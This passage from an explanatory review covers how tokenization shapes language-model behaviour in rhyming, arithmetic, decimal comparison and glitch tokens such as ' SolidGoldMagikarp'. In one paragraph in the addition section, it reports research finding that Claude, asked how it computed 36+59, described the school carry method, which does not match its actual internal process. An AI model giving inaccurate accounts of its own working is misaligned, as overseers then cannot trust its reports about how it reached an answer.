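and gradually increased *c*. For the word "leet", they subtracted the vowel of "feet" and added the vowel of "bed". As *c* grew, the model's suggestions tended to switch from words with the first vowel to words with the second. The model therefore uses these directions when it rhymes, whatever mixture of sound and spelling they represent.

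Next they looked for the component that carries the information to the answer. They ran the model on "clean" and on "track", copied the output of one component at a time from one run into the other, and measured how far this moved the answer from one rhyme towards the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. An attention head (one unit of the attention mechanism) scored 0.48, while the next highest score was 0.19 and the average was 0.002. This head attends to the word to be rhymed and raises the probability of tokens that sound like it.

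Some of those tokens are not English. For "clean", the head promotes a Hindi token pronounced "een", and for "plush" an Arabic one pronounced "sh". These tokens share a sound with the English word but no letters, which makes them the study's best evidence that the model represents sound separately from spelling. When the researchers switched off this head and two similar ones, the model could no longer produce a rhyme as a single token. Instead, it wrote a letter and then an ending, such as "l" and then "ush" to rhyme with "plush", with mixed success.

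McLaughlin and colleagues also plotted the directions for the vowels, using the head's output for 5,742 words to choose the axes. Phoneticians arrange vowels by the position of the tongue, from front to back and from close to open. The plot partly reproduces this arrangement, although a few vowels are clearly out of place. Llama was trained on text, so the pattern must come from the way writers use words. Rhyming verse, misspellings, names written in several scripts, and dictionaries with IPA could all contribute, but McLaughlin and colleagues did not trace the source.

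### Choosing the rhyme before writing the line

A poet has to think of the rhyme before the end of the line, or the line may leave no room for it. A model that produces one token at a time could instead write whatever follows naturally and look for a rhyme only at the last word. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic tested which of these Claude 3.5 Haiku does. In their example, the first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude's second line ends in "rabbit".

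The researchers broke down Claude's internal numbers into features, patterns that each tend to correspond to something recognisable, such as a particular word. Features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. To check whether these features affected the line, the researchers suppressed them there and let Claude continue, and the new line ended with "habit".

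The researchers could also insert a different word. After a first line about the moon that ended in "light", adding the features for "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green", a line that doesn't rhyme but leads sensibly to the inserted word. Across 25 poems, Claude ended the line with the inserted word 70% of the time. The most telling detail, as *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) points out, is that replacing the planned word worked only at the line break, several tokens before the rhyme. If Claude had chosen its rhyme on reaching the last word, a change there should have had more effect.

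This example is good evidence that Claude plans its rhymes, but weaker evidence that it rhymes by sound. "Grab it", "rabbit" and "habit" end in nearly the same letters as well as the same sounds, so Claude could have found these rhymes by matching letters.

It is also unclear how widely models plan like this. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) gives two definitions of planning. Under the stricter one, a model plans at the line break only if replacing its internal numbers there with those from a poem with a different rhyme switches the output to that rhyme. *Planning or Improvisation?* applied a causal test to open models and found that the line break had no influence on the rhyme in any of them. These models were up to about a thousand times smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the available tools for finding features were much coarser, so the negative result may not hold for larger models.

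*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports partial success in finding rhyme planning in Qwen3. The 14-billion-parameter version completes about 60% of couplets with a proper rhyme, or 80% if matching vowels are enough. The researchers replaced the features for the rhyming sound at the end of the first line with those from another couplet, at seven times their normal strength. In the models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, the second line then tended to rhyme with the new sound. However, a model without a plan might respond similarly. If it attends to the first line when a rhyme is due, as the head in Llama does, changing the sound features there will change what it retrieves.

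The better test of a plan is whether the words in the middle of the line set up the rhyme. The substitution changed those words, but when the researchers gave them to an unaltered model, it returned to the original rhyme in nearly 60% of cases. The changed words therefore usually did not set up the new rhyme. Qwen3 seems to prepare its rhymes much less thoroughly than Claude.

### Readers who cannot hear

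People who are born deaf also learn about rhyme without hearing it. In *Rhyme generation by deaf adults* (1989), Hanson and McGarr asked deaf college students for rhymes to about 50 words, and about half of the answers were correct. Most of the correct answers ended in the same letters as the given word, like "blue" and "glue", so a student could find them by spelling alone. The other 30% ended in different letters, like "blue" and "through", so the students also had some knowledge of sound.

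*Rhyme Generation in Deaf Students* (LaSasso, Crain and Leybaert, 2003) separated the two strategies more carefully. Some of its 54 target words had endings with only one pronunciation, such as the "ail" of "sail". The others had endings like the "ear" of "bear", which sounds different in "rear". Anyone who rhymes by spelling will make more mistakes on the second kind. The study compared ten hearing students with two groups of ten students who had been deaf since birth or early childhood. One of the deaf groups had grown up with cued speech, a set of hand signals that distinguishes sounds that look alike on the lips.

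| Group | Correct, consistent endings | Correct, inconsistent endings | Correct rhymes with a different spelling, as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing | 97.5% | 97.6% | 62.5% |
| Deaf, with cued speech | 95.4% | 87.3% | 56.9% |
| Deaf, without cued speech | 85.6% | 75.6% | 33.7% |

The groups were so small that the difference in how much inconsistent endings hurt them was not statistically reliable. They differed more clearly in the last column, where students without cued speech relied more on spelling, and those who could see every sound of English on the speaker's face and hands performed much like hearing students. PhonologyBench sorts its words only by how common they are. Dividing them by the consistency of their endings would show how far a model's rhymes depend on spelling.

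Skilled deaf rhymers can judge rhyme without relying on spelling. MacSweeney, Waters and colleagues (2008), in *Phonological processing in deaf signers*, showed pairs of pictures to 20 adults who were born profoundly deaf and asked whether the English words for them rhymed. The rhyming words were spelled differently, as in "chair" and "bear". The deaf adults judged an average of 26.2 of 30 pairs correctly, compared with 28.3 for hearing adults. MacSweeney and colleagues had selected deaf people who read well and had already done well at rhyming, so the scores don't show how well deaf readers typically judge rhyme.

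People can therefore grasp rhyme well without hearing, which removes one reason to think that a text-only model never could. But deaf people do not learn rhyme from text alone. They can watch lips, feel their own mouths when they speak, and often receive years of speech training. Of MacSweeney's 20 participants, 18 had attended schools that taught mainly in spoken English. *Speechreading Ability Is Related to Phonological Awareness and Single-Word Reading* cites a correlation of 0.46 between deaf people's skill at lip-reading and their performance on tasks such as rhyme judgement. Lip-reading gives incomplete information, since *Seeing speech* notes that "bark", "mark" and "park" look the same on the lips. However, a lip-reader can still learn that these three words rhyme without being able to tell them apart.

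A text-only model has no such access to speech, though it has far more text than any person could read, including pronunciation guides. Deaf readers also see every letter, while the model receives tokens. Their mistakes can reflect limited access to sound, but cannot show how much harm tokenization does.

Deaf readers show how little the sound of words may matter for other purposes. In *Orthographic and Phonological Code Activation in Deaf and Hearing Readers*, deaf adults scored 65% on a test of picking out the word that sounded different, against 88% for hearing adults, but the two groups did not differ reliably in reading comprehension. *Reading without phonology* tested skilled deaf readers of Spanish on invented words that sound exactly like real ones. Hearing readers often mistook these for real words, while the deaf readers rejected them as easily as any other invented word.

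## Numbers and arithmetic

A digit's value depends on its place. The 3 in 352 means three hundred and the 3 in 36 means thirty, so a person adding long numbers on paper lines up units with units and tens with tens. A language model receives numbers as tokens, and some tokenizers split them into pieces that do not line up this way. Researchers can change how the digits are grouped without retraining the model, which makes arithmetic a cleaner test of tokenization than counting letters or rhyming.

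### How tokenizers split numbers

Older tokenizers treated numbers like any other text, so byte-pair encoding gave a string of digits its own token only if the string was frequent enough. Singh and Strouse (2024) show in *Tokenization counts* that the result was haphazard for GPT-3, whose vocabulary has a token for 710 but not for 711. Numbers of the same length could be split in different places, and the model had to learn to add them however they were split.

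Most newer tokenizers follow a fixed rule for digits, which they apply before any merging.

| Rule | 1234567 becomes | Models |
|---|---|---|
| By frequency | depends on the number | GPT-3, GPT-J, Claude 2.1 |
| Up to three digits, from the left | 123 456 7 | GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, Llama 3, probably recent Claude models |
| Up to three digits, from the right | 1 234 567 | Arcee Trinity Large |
| Single digits | 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 | PaLM, Llama 1 and 2, early Mistral models, Qwen, Gemma, Gemini 2.5 |

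The evidence for Claude and Gemini is indirect. For *AI-rithmetic* (2026), Bie, Dick and colleagues sent numbers of increasing length to the companies' token counters. The count rose by one per digit for Gemini 2.5 and by one for every three digits for Claude Opus 4.1. Token counts from September 2026 in Desyatirikov's *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) suggest that newer Claude models also group digits in threes.

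Splitting numbers into groups of up to three digits requires 1,110 vocabulary entries (10 + 100 + 1,000) and encodes a long number in about a third as many tokens as it has digits. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) notes that such groups suit mathematics better than dates. The year 2026, for example, is split into 202 and 6.

### One sum, two groupings

Singh and Strouse illustrate the problem with the sum 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536. Grouped from the left, it reads

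830|208|0 + 352|945|6 = 118|315|36.

The two numbers' first tokens, 830 and 352, add up to 1182, and a carry from the next pair makes this 1183. But the first token of the answer holds only three digits, 118, so the 3 goes at the start of the second token. This moves the digits from the second pair by one place too, so no token in the answer is the sum of the two tokens in the same position.

Grouped from the right, the sum reads

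8|302|080 + 3|529|456 = 11|831|536.

Now 080 + 456 = 536, 302 + 529 = 831 and 8 + 3 = 11. In this example, no carry passes from one group to the next.

Grouping digits from the left works well when both numbers and their sum have the same length. In 1234567 + 1234567 = 2469134, each number splits into 123|456|7 and the answer into 246|913|4, so each group in the answer is the sum of the groups in the same position, apart from one carry. Grouping from the left works less well when the answer has an extra digit, because each of its groups then covers different place values from the groups in the question.

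### Errors in the fourth digit

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 group digits from the left, but commas force the models to group them from the right, because no token in their vocabulary combines digits with a comma. Singh and Strouse tested the March 2023 versions of both models on 90 additions of seven- to nine-digit numbers, written with and without commas. Each prompt began with eight solved examples in the same format. GPT-3.5 got 75.6% of the sums right without commas and 97.8% with them. GPT-4 improved from 84.4% to 98.9%.

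Commas might help for other reasons. They are a familiar way to write long numbers, and the extra tokens give the model more computation. To test the first explanation, Singh and Strouse replaced the commas with spaces, full stops, dollar signs or hash signs, as in 8#302#080. These worked about as well. To test the second, they placed separators so that the numbers kept their left grouping. This added just as many tokens but did not help, and often made the results worse. The experiment therefore comes close to changing only the units, as the substitution test requires.

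They then had GPT-3.5 solve 1,300 sums with answers of controlled length. With plain numbers, it was right about 94% of the time when the answer was as long as one of the two numbers, but only 8.25% of the time when it was longer than both. In nearly all the failures, the first three digits were correct and the fourth was wrong. In the worked sum above, the fourth digit is the 3 that comes from the first pair of tokens but belongs in the second token of the answer. Having more carries makes a sum harder for people, but it had no clear effect on GPT-3.5.

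Accuracy seems to depend on how the answer's digits line up with those of the numbers being added, rather than on how the two numbers line up with each other. Of the 900 sums whose answer was as long as one of the numbers, 600 had numbers of different lengths, so their tokens stood for different place values. For example, the token 123 counts hundred-thousands in 12345678 but ten-thousands in 1234567. GPT-3.5 made only 56 errors in all 900 sums, so it solved at least 90% of those 600.

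The model could also fix the grouping itself. When the examples led it to rewrite the numbers with commas before adding them, it did nearly as well as when the question already had commas. Putting commas only in the answer helped less. The failure therefore came from how the numbers were split into tokens, and the model could work around it but did not do so unprompted. The effect of grouping was weaker in the June 2023 version of GPT-4, then grew again in GPT-4 Turbo, which Singh and Strouse presume to be a smaller model.

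### Longer numbers and newer models

The finding has influenced at least one commercial tokenizer. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) cites Singh and Strouse as the reason for grouping digits from the right. *TokEval* (2026), a set of measures for comparing tokenizers, includes a score for this grouping. OpenAI continued to group digits from the left for GPT-5.

Bie and colleagues, at Google, asked GPT-5 and five other models to add pairs of numbers with 1 to 100 digits. All six became much less accurate as the numbers got longer. Two kinds of mistake account for 63% of GPT-5's errors, 88% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In the first kind, the model shifts one number sideways, so that it adds 5555550 and 123456 instead of 555555 and 123456. In the second, the model carries when a column adds up to 9 or fails to carry when a column adds up to 10.

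The sideways shifts reflect the tokenizer. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which have three-digit tokens, most often shifted a number by three places, whereas the Gemini and Gemma models, which have single-digit tokens, typically shifted it by one. GPT-5 was also more accurate on numbers whose length was a multiple of three. At those lengths, no shorter token is left over, so grouping the digits from the left or from the right gives the same tokens.

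Yet the models with single-digit tokens made more of these shifts overall. A 60-digit number takes 60 tokens in Gemini and 20 in GPT-5, so Gemini has more tokens to keep aligned. Bie and colleagues suggest that longer tokens may reduce misalignment, as long as their lengths do not vary.

Carry errors have no obvious link to tokens. They look roughly like independent accidents, so if a model gets each borderline carry wrong with probability *p*, it gets through *n* of them without error with probability

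(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Numbers of about 75 digits typically produce 15 borderline carries. At an error rate of *p* = 2% per borderline carry, a model would get all 15 right only 74% of the time.

Models from different companies differ in far more than their tokenizers, so Singh and Strouse called for training the same model on the same data with different number tokens. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models identical except for the tokenizer. But the tokenizers also differ in how they treat words, and their benchmark includes only 20 basic mathematics questions, plus variants of them.

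In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) trained small models with 117 million parameters on the same kinds of arithmetic problems, changing only how the models received and produced numbers.

| Share of exactly correct answers | Up to three digits per token | One digit per token | BitTokens (one token per number) |
|---|---|---|---|
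| Addition | 92.6% | 96.2% | 97.7% |
| Multiplication | 29.0% | 78.4% | 97.8% |
| Division | 37.9% | 51.4% | 98.2% |

Splitting numbers into single digits worked far better for multiplication than splitting them into groups of digits. Some of the advantage may come from extra computation, since an answer in single digits took about 18 output tokens instead of 10.

BitTokens, the method Kreitner and colleagues propose, scored highest with the coarsest units. It represents every number with the same token and adds the number's value to that token's embedding in the 64-bit binary format that computers use for decimals. For example, 6.5 is 1.101 × 2² in binary, and separate parts of the embedding record the sign, the power of two and the binary digits. The embedding therefore encodes the value directly, unlike an ordinary token number. Large units don't prevent arithmetic if the model can read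 the values they contain.

A disadvantage of BitTokens is that the model must produce the whole answer in one step. When Kreitner and colleagues trained separate models to average a list of numbers, BitTokens did much worse than ordinary tokens, which let a model work out the answer a few digits at a time.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

A model whose tokens hold several digits must compute all the digits of an output token in one forward pass. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, point out that a model with single-digit tokens has an easier task because it can leave later digits to later passes. But the single-digit model still writes the leftmost digit first, and that digit may depend on a carry from the digits to its right.

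*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=" without written working. The model uses two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer. Its features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. The other path finds the last digit. Its features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for a sum ending in 5. Claude answers 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The estimate can be off by a few units without changing the answer, because the nearest alternatives, 85 and 105, are each ten away from 95.

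People who learned addition at school do something similar for the last digit, since they know by heart that 6 and 9 make 15. They then carry the 1 and add it to the 3 and the 5, so they can't finish the tens until they have added the units. Claude instead estimates the size of the sum separately, then combines the two results.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the school method, including the carried 1. They traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same two paths as before. They say the mismatch arises because the model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to do addition through a separate process.

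The feature for 6 plus 9 is also active outside written sums. In a list of references, it helps Claude predict that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, counting from 1959. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 plus 9, Claude predicted 1998, which is good evidence that Claude uses the feature to calculate. However, the researchers traced these computations in a simplified copy of the model, and they got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

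Other models may find the last digit in a similar way. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, a curve that circles as it climbs, and proposes that they add with a "Clock" algorithm. In a simplified version, the digits 0 to 9 sit 36 degrees apart on a dial. The last digit of 36 + 59 comes from adding the angles of 6 (216 degrees) and 9 (324 degrees). The total is 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180, the position of 5.

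*Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds signs of such dials in the embeddings of GPT-2's number tokens. A probe could tell almost perfectly whether a number was even and what its last digit was, but did no better than chance on remainders after division by 3, 7 or 9. In models trained for the study to add six-digit numbers, the circular pattern appeared when the tokenizer split each number into two three-digit tokens, but not when most numbers were single tokens. There are 900,000 six-digit numbers, so each one appears rarely in training, which may be why the models with single-token numbers did not learn the pattern.

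Language models do seem to learn which digits a three-digit token contains. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, had Llama 3 add numbers below 1,000, each of which it reads as a single token. Most of its wrong answers missed the correct sum by an exact multiple of 10 or 100, meaning it got one digit wrong and the rest right. If it had worked only with approximate sizes, its errors should usually have been small and irregular. The digits are probably easier to learn than the letters of words because there are only 1,000 three-digit tokens, and they often appear in sequences and calculations that show how they are related.

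Developers can also encourage these patterns without changing the tokens. *Manifold Pretraining Engineering* (2026) describes training that pushes a model's representations of numbers in ordinary web text towards a helix. Accuracy on addition, averaged over the course of training, rose by 13.0 percentage points in a model with 53 million parameters and by 43.5 points in one with 190 million.

### Is 9.11 larger than 9.9?

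*Number Cookbook* (2024) reports that models that could solve difficult mathematics problems also made surprising errors, such as treating 9.11 as larger than 9.9. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes this error to tokenization. Tokenizers often split the two numbers into 9|.|11 and 9|.|9. According to this explanation, the model compares the last tokens and ranks 9.11 higher because 11 is more than 9.

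However, a model can make this mistake without a token for 11. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) reproduces an answer from Qwen2.5, which splits numbers into single digits. When asked whether 9.11 or 9.8 is larger, the model wrote that .11 is greater than .8 because 11 is greater than 8. A pupil who reads the digits after the point as a whole number would make the same error. Claude's account of its addition shows that such explanations can be unreliable, but Qwen's wrong answer is evidence even if its explanation is inaccurate.

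The same number tokens can also lead to different answers depending on the prompt's layout. Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, asked a Llama 3.1 model with eight billion parameters whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger. The model nearly always answered wrongly when the prompt was laid out as a chat or as a question and answer, but correctly when the layout was plainer. Sandoval also compared two layouts for three other pairs (8.7 and 8.12, 7.85 and 7.9, and 3.4 and 3.25), and the model answered correctly in both, although comparing the last tokens as whole numbers would have given the wrong answer for each pair.

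Sandoval ran each prompt 1,000 times, but with settings that make the model choose its most probable token every time, so the repetitions add little evidence. He tested only five pairs of numbers, and the model failed on one other, 10.9 and 10.11. Still, tokenization alone does not easily explain the results.

Transluce, a research laboratory that builds tools for examining AI models, proposed another cause in 2024. It looked at which neurons were active when a Llama 3.1 model of the same size made the mistake, and found groups associated with Bible verses and with dates, particularly the date of the September 11 attacks. When the researchers suppressed these neurons, the model gave the correct answer. The explanation is plausible because 9/11 comes after 9/9 on a calendar and verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:9. It might also explain why the model failed on 9.11 but not on 8.12, which has no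 comparable association.

Transluce changed the neurons and saw the answer change, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. But the labels "dates" and "Bible verses" summarise the texts that activate these neurons most, and the neurons may have other functions. A change of layout was also enough to reverse the model's answer in Sandoval's tests, so suppressing the neurons might have changed it for some other reason. The experiment supports the claim that associations with dates and Bible verses contributed to the error in one small model. It does not rule out a contribution from tokenization, because a single token for 11 could strengthen the association with a date.

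Other comparisons also suggest that the split matters less than people assumed. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) finds similar patterns in Qwen3, which splits numbers into single characters, and Olmo3, which mostly uses three-digit groups. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026), probes identified the larger of two numbers more accurately than the models' own answers did, especially for long numbers, so the information had survived tokenization. The problem has also largely disappeared from leading models. When Kreitner and colleagues asked for the largest or smallest number in short lists, many containing numbers with the same first digits, GPT-5 was right 98.8% of the time with almost no written reasoning.

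### Written working and tools

Language models can fail at elementary arithmetic despite their great mathematical ability. Bie and colleagues note that models from Google and OpenAI have won medals in international mathematics competitions, and that mathematicians use such models to solve open problems.

Language models calculate much better when they write out their working. Kreitner and colleagues tested GPT-5 at its lowest and highest reasoning settings on numbers with up to 15 significant digits.

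| GPT-5 | Correct, least reasoning | Correct, most reasoning | Tokens per problem, most reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 76.6% | 98.4% | 3,779 |
| Multiplication | 14.2% | 97.8% | 8,749 |
| Division | 6.6% | 91.4% | 16,165 |

At the lowest setting, each problem took about 21 tokens. Kreitner and colleagues told the models not to use calculators but could not check what happened inside the companies' systems, so the high scores are upper limits.

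Tokenization is probably not the main obstacle to multiplying without written reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash splits numbers into single digits, yet it got 13.6% of the multiplications right this way, about the same as GPT-5. Multiplying two eight-digit numbers by the school method takes 64 one-digit products, which then have to be added up. Written reasoning lets the model record these intermediate results and group the digits to suit the calculation.

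Running code avoids nearly all of this work. When Bie and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro run code, it usually added the numbers with a few lines of Python, and it was the only system whose accuracy did not fall sharply with length. It still occasionally made mistakes because it ran no code or miscopied the program's answer.

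## Glitch tokens

The failures at spelling, rhyme and arithmetic mostly involve tokens that appear often in a model's training data, but a vocabulary can also contain tokens that appear there rarely or never. When one of these is in a prompt, the model may fail to repeat it, mistake it for another word, or reply with something unrelated to the request. *Glitch Tokens*, an entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this research first appeared, defines them as tokens that cause anomalous output. How common they are depends heavily on how one narrows this broad definition.

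### Strings that GPT-3 could not repeat

Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins discovered glitch tokens by accident in January 2023, during a training programme for AI safety researchers. They were sorting the embeddings of GPT-2's and GPT-J's 50,257 tokens into clusters, most of which contained tokens with related meanings. When they looked up the token nearest to the centre of each cluster, they kept getting the same few strings, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " attRot", which were unrelated to the rest of the cluster.

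Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, give the distances. In GPT-J, " SolidGoldMagikarp" lies 0.06 from the average of all embeddings, whereas a typical token lies 1.00 from it. This explains why the string turned up in so many clusters. In a space with thousands of dimensions, unrelated directions are almost at right angles, so two unrelated tokens at distances *a* and *b* from the average are about

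√(*a*² + *b*²)

apart. For two typical tokens this gives 1.41, but for a typical token and " SolidGoldMagikarp" it gives 1.00. The odd token is therefore closer to almost everything than other tokens are. A position near the average is not a reliable sign of a glitch token, though. In GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, the same kind of token lies unusually far from the average.

Rumbelow and Watkins then asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat the strings, using twelve slightly different wordings. GPT-3 replied that it could not hear, spelled out unrelated words, or insulted them. It answered "StreamerBot" with "You're a jerk." ChatGPT took " SolidGoldMagikarp" for the word "distribute". Roughly 15% of GPT-3's replies contained " newcom", an ordinary token that the GPT models could repeat without trouble. Swapping single quotation marks for double ones could change the reply completely. Of the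 374 suspicious tokens they collected, they considered 133 "truly weird". ChatGPT or GPT-3 could readily reproduce the rest in some circumstances.

They also ran a more controlled test on three smaller models. In each prompt, they showed the model three strings with their copies and then asked it to copy a fourth.

| Copied correctly | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 anomalous tokens | 21% | 51% | 20% |
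| 100 English words | 82% | 98% | 100% |
| 100 nonsense strings | 89% | 94% | 100% |

The nonsense strings are the most informative control. Most of them were presumably absent from GPT-J's training data, yet the model copied them all, because the tokenizer splits such strings into short tokens that the model has learned. The model can therefore handle new text, but it has trouble when a string arrives as a single token it has not learned.

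### Usernames, shop pages and " petertodd"

Many of the strings come from pages of mechanically repeated text. "SolidGoldMagikarp" and "TheNitromeFan" are the usernames of Reddit users who posted prolifically in a forum where members count upwards together, one number per post. "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" comes from the code of an online shop, and others come from the log files of computer games. Such pages can repeat a string often enough for it to become a token, even if hardly anyone uses it in a sentence. Land and Bartolo traced several tokens of StarCoder2, a family of models for writing code, to one document that repeated a long nonsense word to illustrate the maximum length of variable names. Other glitch tokens are leftover fragments of longer strings, such as " TheNitrome".

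The token that attracted the most attention was " petertodd", probably the username of a cryptocurrency developer. Watkins (2023), in *The ‘ petertodd’ phenomenon*, reports that when he asked GPT-3 to repeat it "immediately!", the model spelled out "Nothing is fair in this world of madness!" letter by letter in about half the runs. When he asked the same model 250 times which character in the Bible was closest to " petertodd", the most common answer was Satan, with 75 mentions. For *The Lord of the Rings*, it was Sauron, with 78. A later version of GPT-3 tended to write about other things. Of 2,000 poems that Watkins requested about " petertodd", 1,042 mentioned Leilan, a character from a Japanese mobile game, and only twelve mentioned " petertodd".

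Watkins concluded that machine learning theory might explain why the token caused erratic behaviour, but not why it caused this particular kind. Some readers suspected that the model had formed a concept of an ultimate enemy, which would appear in every language model under a different name. Others thought that the output was essentially random and that people were reading meaning into it, as they do with tarot cards. A third suggestion was that the token's embedding happened to point in a direction meaning something like "antagonist", without matching any particular word. Religion Watch's *Self-generated spirituality by AI?* reports that GPT often presented the tokens " petertodd" and " Leilan" as opposing cosmic forces.

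Watkins's control prompts are evidence that the associations weren't purely random. When he asked the later version of GPT-3 what you get by crossing " petertodd" with language, about 35% of its answers mentioned artificial intelligence, compared with 4% for the invented name "petertogg" and 6% for " gmaxwell", a glitch token from another developer's username. But the associations changed from one version of GPT-3 to another, which is hard to reconcile with a concept that all language models share. In the later version, for example, the Biblical character closest to " petertodd" was the priest Melchizedek.

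Some of the drama in the outputs also came from the prompts. One reader of *SolidGoldMagikarp II* gave GPT-3 a list of glitch tokens, presented them as a coded language, and asked for a sentence in which the language's inventor described itself. GPT-3 wrote about a "powerful being". When the reader left out the list, GPT-3 still wrote about a "sentient being" striving to fulfil its purpose.

The simplest explanation is that the token kept a few weak associations from training, which the wording of the prompts and each version's tendencies then amplified. Researchers can no longer test this on the original models, which OpenAI withdrew in January 2024. Before then, Watkins repeated some of the early experiments (*′ petertodd’’s last stand*, 2024). GPT-3 had once responded to a string of question marks and hyphens with an insult every time. It now did so in only about 3% of runs and repeated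 the string correctly in the rest. Watkins infers that the model's parameters had changed slightly in the meantime, which would mean that a small difference in parameters can separate a glitch from a normal reply.

### Why some embeddings stay untrained

Developers build a vocabulary from one collection of text and often train the model on another. If a string is frequent in the first collection but missing from the second, it gets a token that never appears in the model's training data.

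Training changes a token's input embedding only when the token appears in the input. The one exception is weight decay, a common technique that shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every step. If η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay, an embedding *e*₀ that never appears in the input will, after *T* steps, have become

*e*_T = (1 − ηλ)^T *e*₀.

With ηλ = 0.00001, for example, the token's embedding shrinks to about 5% of its original length after 300,000 steps. Without weight decay, it keeps its random starting values. In both cases, the embedding contains no information about the string.

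The model has a second table of embeddings for output, which it uses to score every token as a candidate for the next position. Each training step raises the score of the token that actually comes next and lowers the others. For a token that never comes next, every step changes its output embedding *u* to

*u* − η*p**h*,

where *h* is the model's internal representation at that position and *p* is the probability it gave the token. (This leaves out weight decay and other refinements.) All unused tokens receive similar pushes, so their output embeddings end up pointing in much the same direction, and the model learns to give them all very low scores. Repeating such a token is then doubly difficult, because the model cannot tell what it has received and has also learned never to produce it.

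Some models, including GPT-2, use one table for both input and output embeddings, so training updates on the output side also move the input embeddings. GPT-J keeps separate tables, which may be one reason its odd tokens are arranged differently. It cannot be the only reason, since GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL each use a single table and their odd tokens are still arranged differently from each other.

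Untrained embeddings can also make different tokens hard to tell apart. Several of GPT-J's anomalous tokens have embeddings within 0.063 of the average, so any two of them are at most 0.126 apart, compared with about 1.41 for two typical tokens. The tokenizer gives each string its own number, but the embedding table converts these tokens' numbers into almost the same input, much as two different spectra (metamers) can produce the same colour. The inputs are not identical, so later layers could in principle still separate them.

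Land and Bartolo saw this kind of confusion when they asked commercial models to copy lists of strings. One reply included a warning that the second and third items were identical to the first, although all three were different.

### Measuring under-training

Land and Bartolo turned the mechanism into two indicators. For models with separate tables, they use the length of a token's input embedding,

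‖*e*ᵢ‖ = √(Σⱼ *e*ᵢⱼ²),

which should be close to zero if weight decay has been shrinking it throughout training.

For models with a shared table, they start from *n* tokens that the model almost certainly never saw, such as placeholders or bytes that UTF-8 does not use. They average the output embeddings of these tokens,

*u*_ref = (1/*n*) Σ *u*ᵢ,

and measure how far every other token's output embedding points away from that average:

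*C*ᵢ = 1 − (*u*ᵢ · *u*_ref) / (‖*u*ᵢ‖ ‖*u*_ref‖).

The result is 0 when an embedding points in the same direction as the average and 1 when the two are at right angles, so low values are suspicious.

An indicator alone does not prove that a token causes problems, so Land and Bartolo tested the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary with three prompts that make repetition almost inevitable. One prompt shows a device copying the same string about twenty times. They counted a token as confirmed only if the model gave it a probability below 1% in all three prompts.

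They could check the method on the OLMo model because its developers had shared statistics on its training text. Both indicators closely tracked how often each token had occurred in training, from tokens that never appeared to the most frequent. When they prompted OLMo with all 49,575 testable tokens instead of the top 2%, the number of confirmed tokens rose only from 175 to 191.

Across the models they tested, the confirmed tokens typically made up between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary, with some exceptions in both directions.

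| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Confirmed as under-trained |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 67 |
| GPT-J | 50,400 | 200 |
| Phi-2 | 50,295 | 103 |
| GPT-NeoX | 50,277 | 10 |
| OLMo v1.7 | 50,280 | 178 |
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 256,000 | 3,161 |
| Gemma, 7 billion parameters | 256,000 | 800 |

GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2 both use GPT-2's tokenizer, so all three models encode " SolidGoldMagikarp" as the same token. Land and Bartolo confirmed the token as under-trained in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2, so the problem cannot lie in the token alone. The vocabulary was built for different data, and the training text for GPT-J and Phi-2 probably contained the string less often than GPT-2's did.

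The developers of GPT-NeoX built its vocabulary from the text they trained the model on, and only ten tokens failed. OLMo uses the same tokenizer but was trained on different text, and 178 failed. The two Gemma models share a vocabulary too, but about four times as many tokens failed in the smaller one, so the model and its training also matter.

These counts leave out some tokens that can make a model behave incorrectly. Land and Bartolo note that their test can miss such tokens, mainly because its threshold is strict and its prompts repeat the token so often.

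### From 0.4% to 17% of a vocabulary

In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) use a much broader definition. They asked ten recent open models to repeat each token in their vocabularies, spell it, and count its characters. A token counted as a glitch if the model failed any of the three tasks. By this standard, glitch tokens made up between 11.86% (in Qwen3.8-27B) and 19.50% (in a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model) of the vocabulary.

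The figures for two closely related Llama models with eight billion parameters and vocabularies of the same size show how much the definition matters.

| Definition | Model | Tokens | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability below 1% in three repetition prompts | Llama 3 | 556 | 0.4% |
| Fails to repeat the token | Llama 3.1 | 11,733 | 9.1% |
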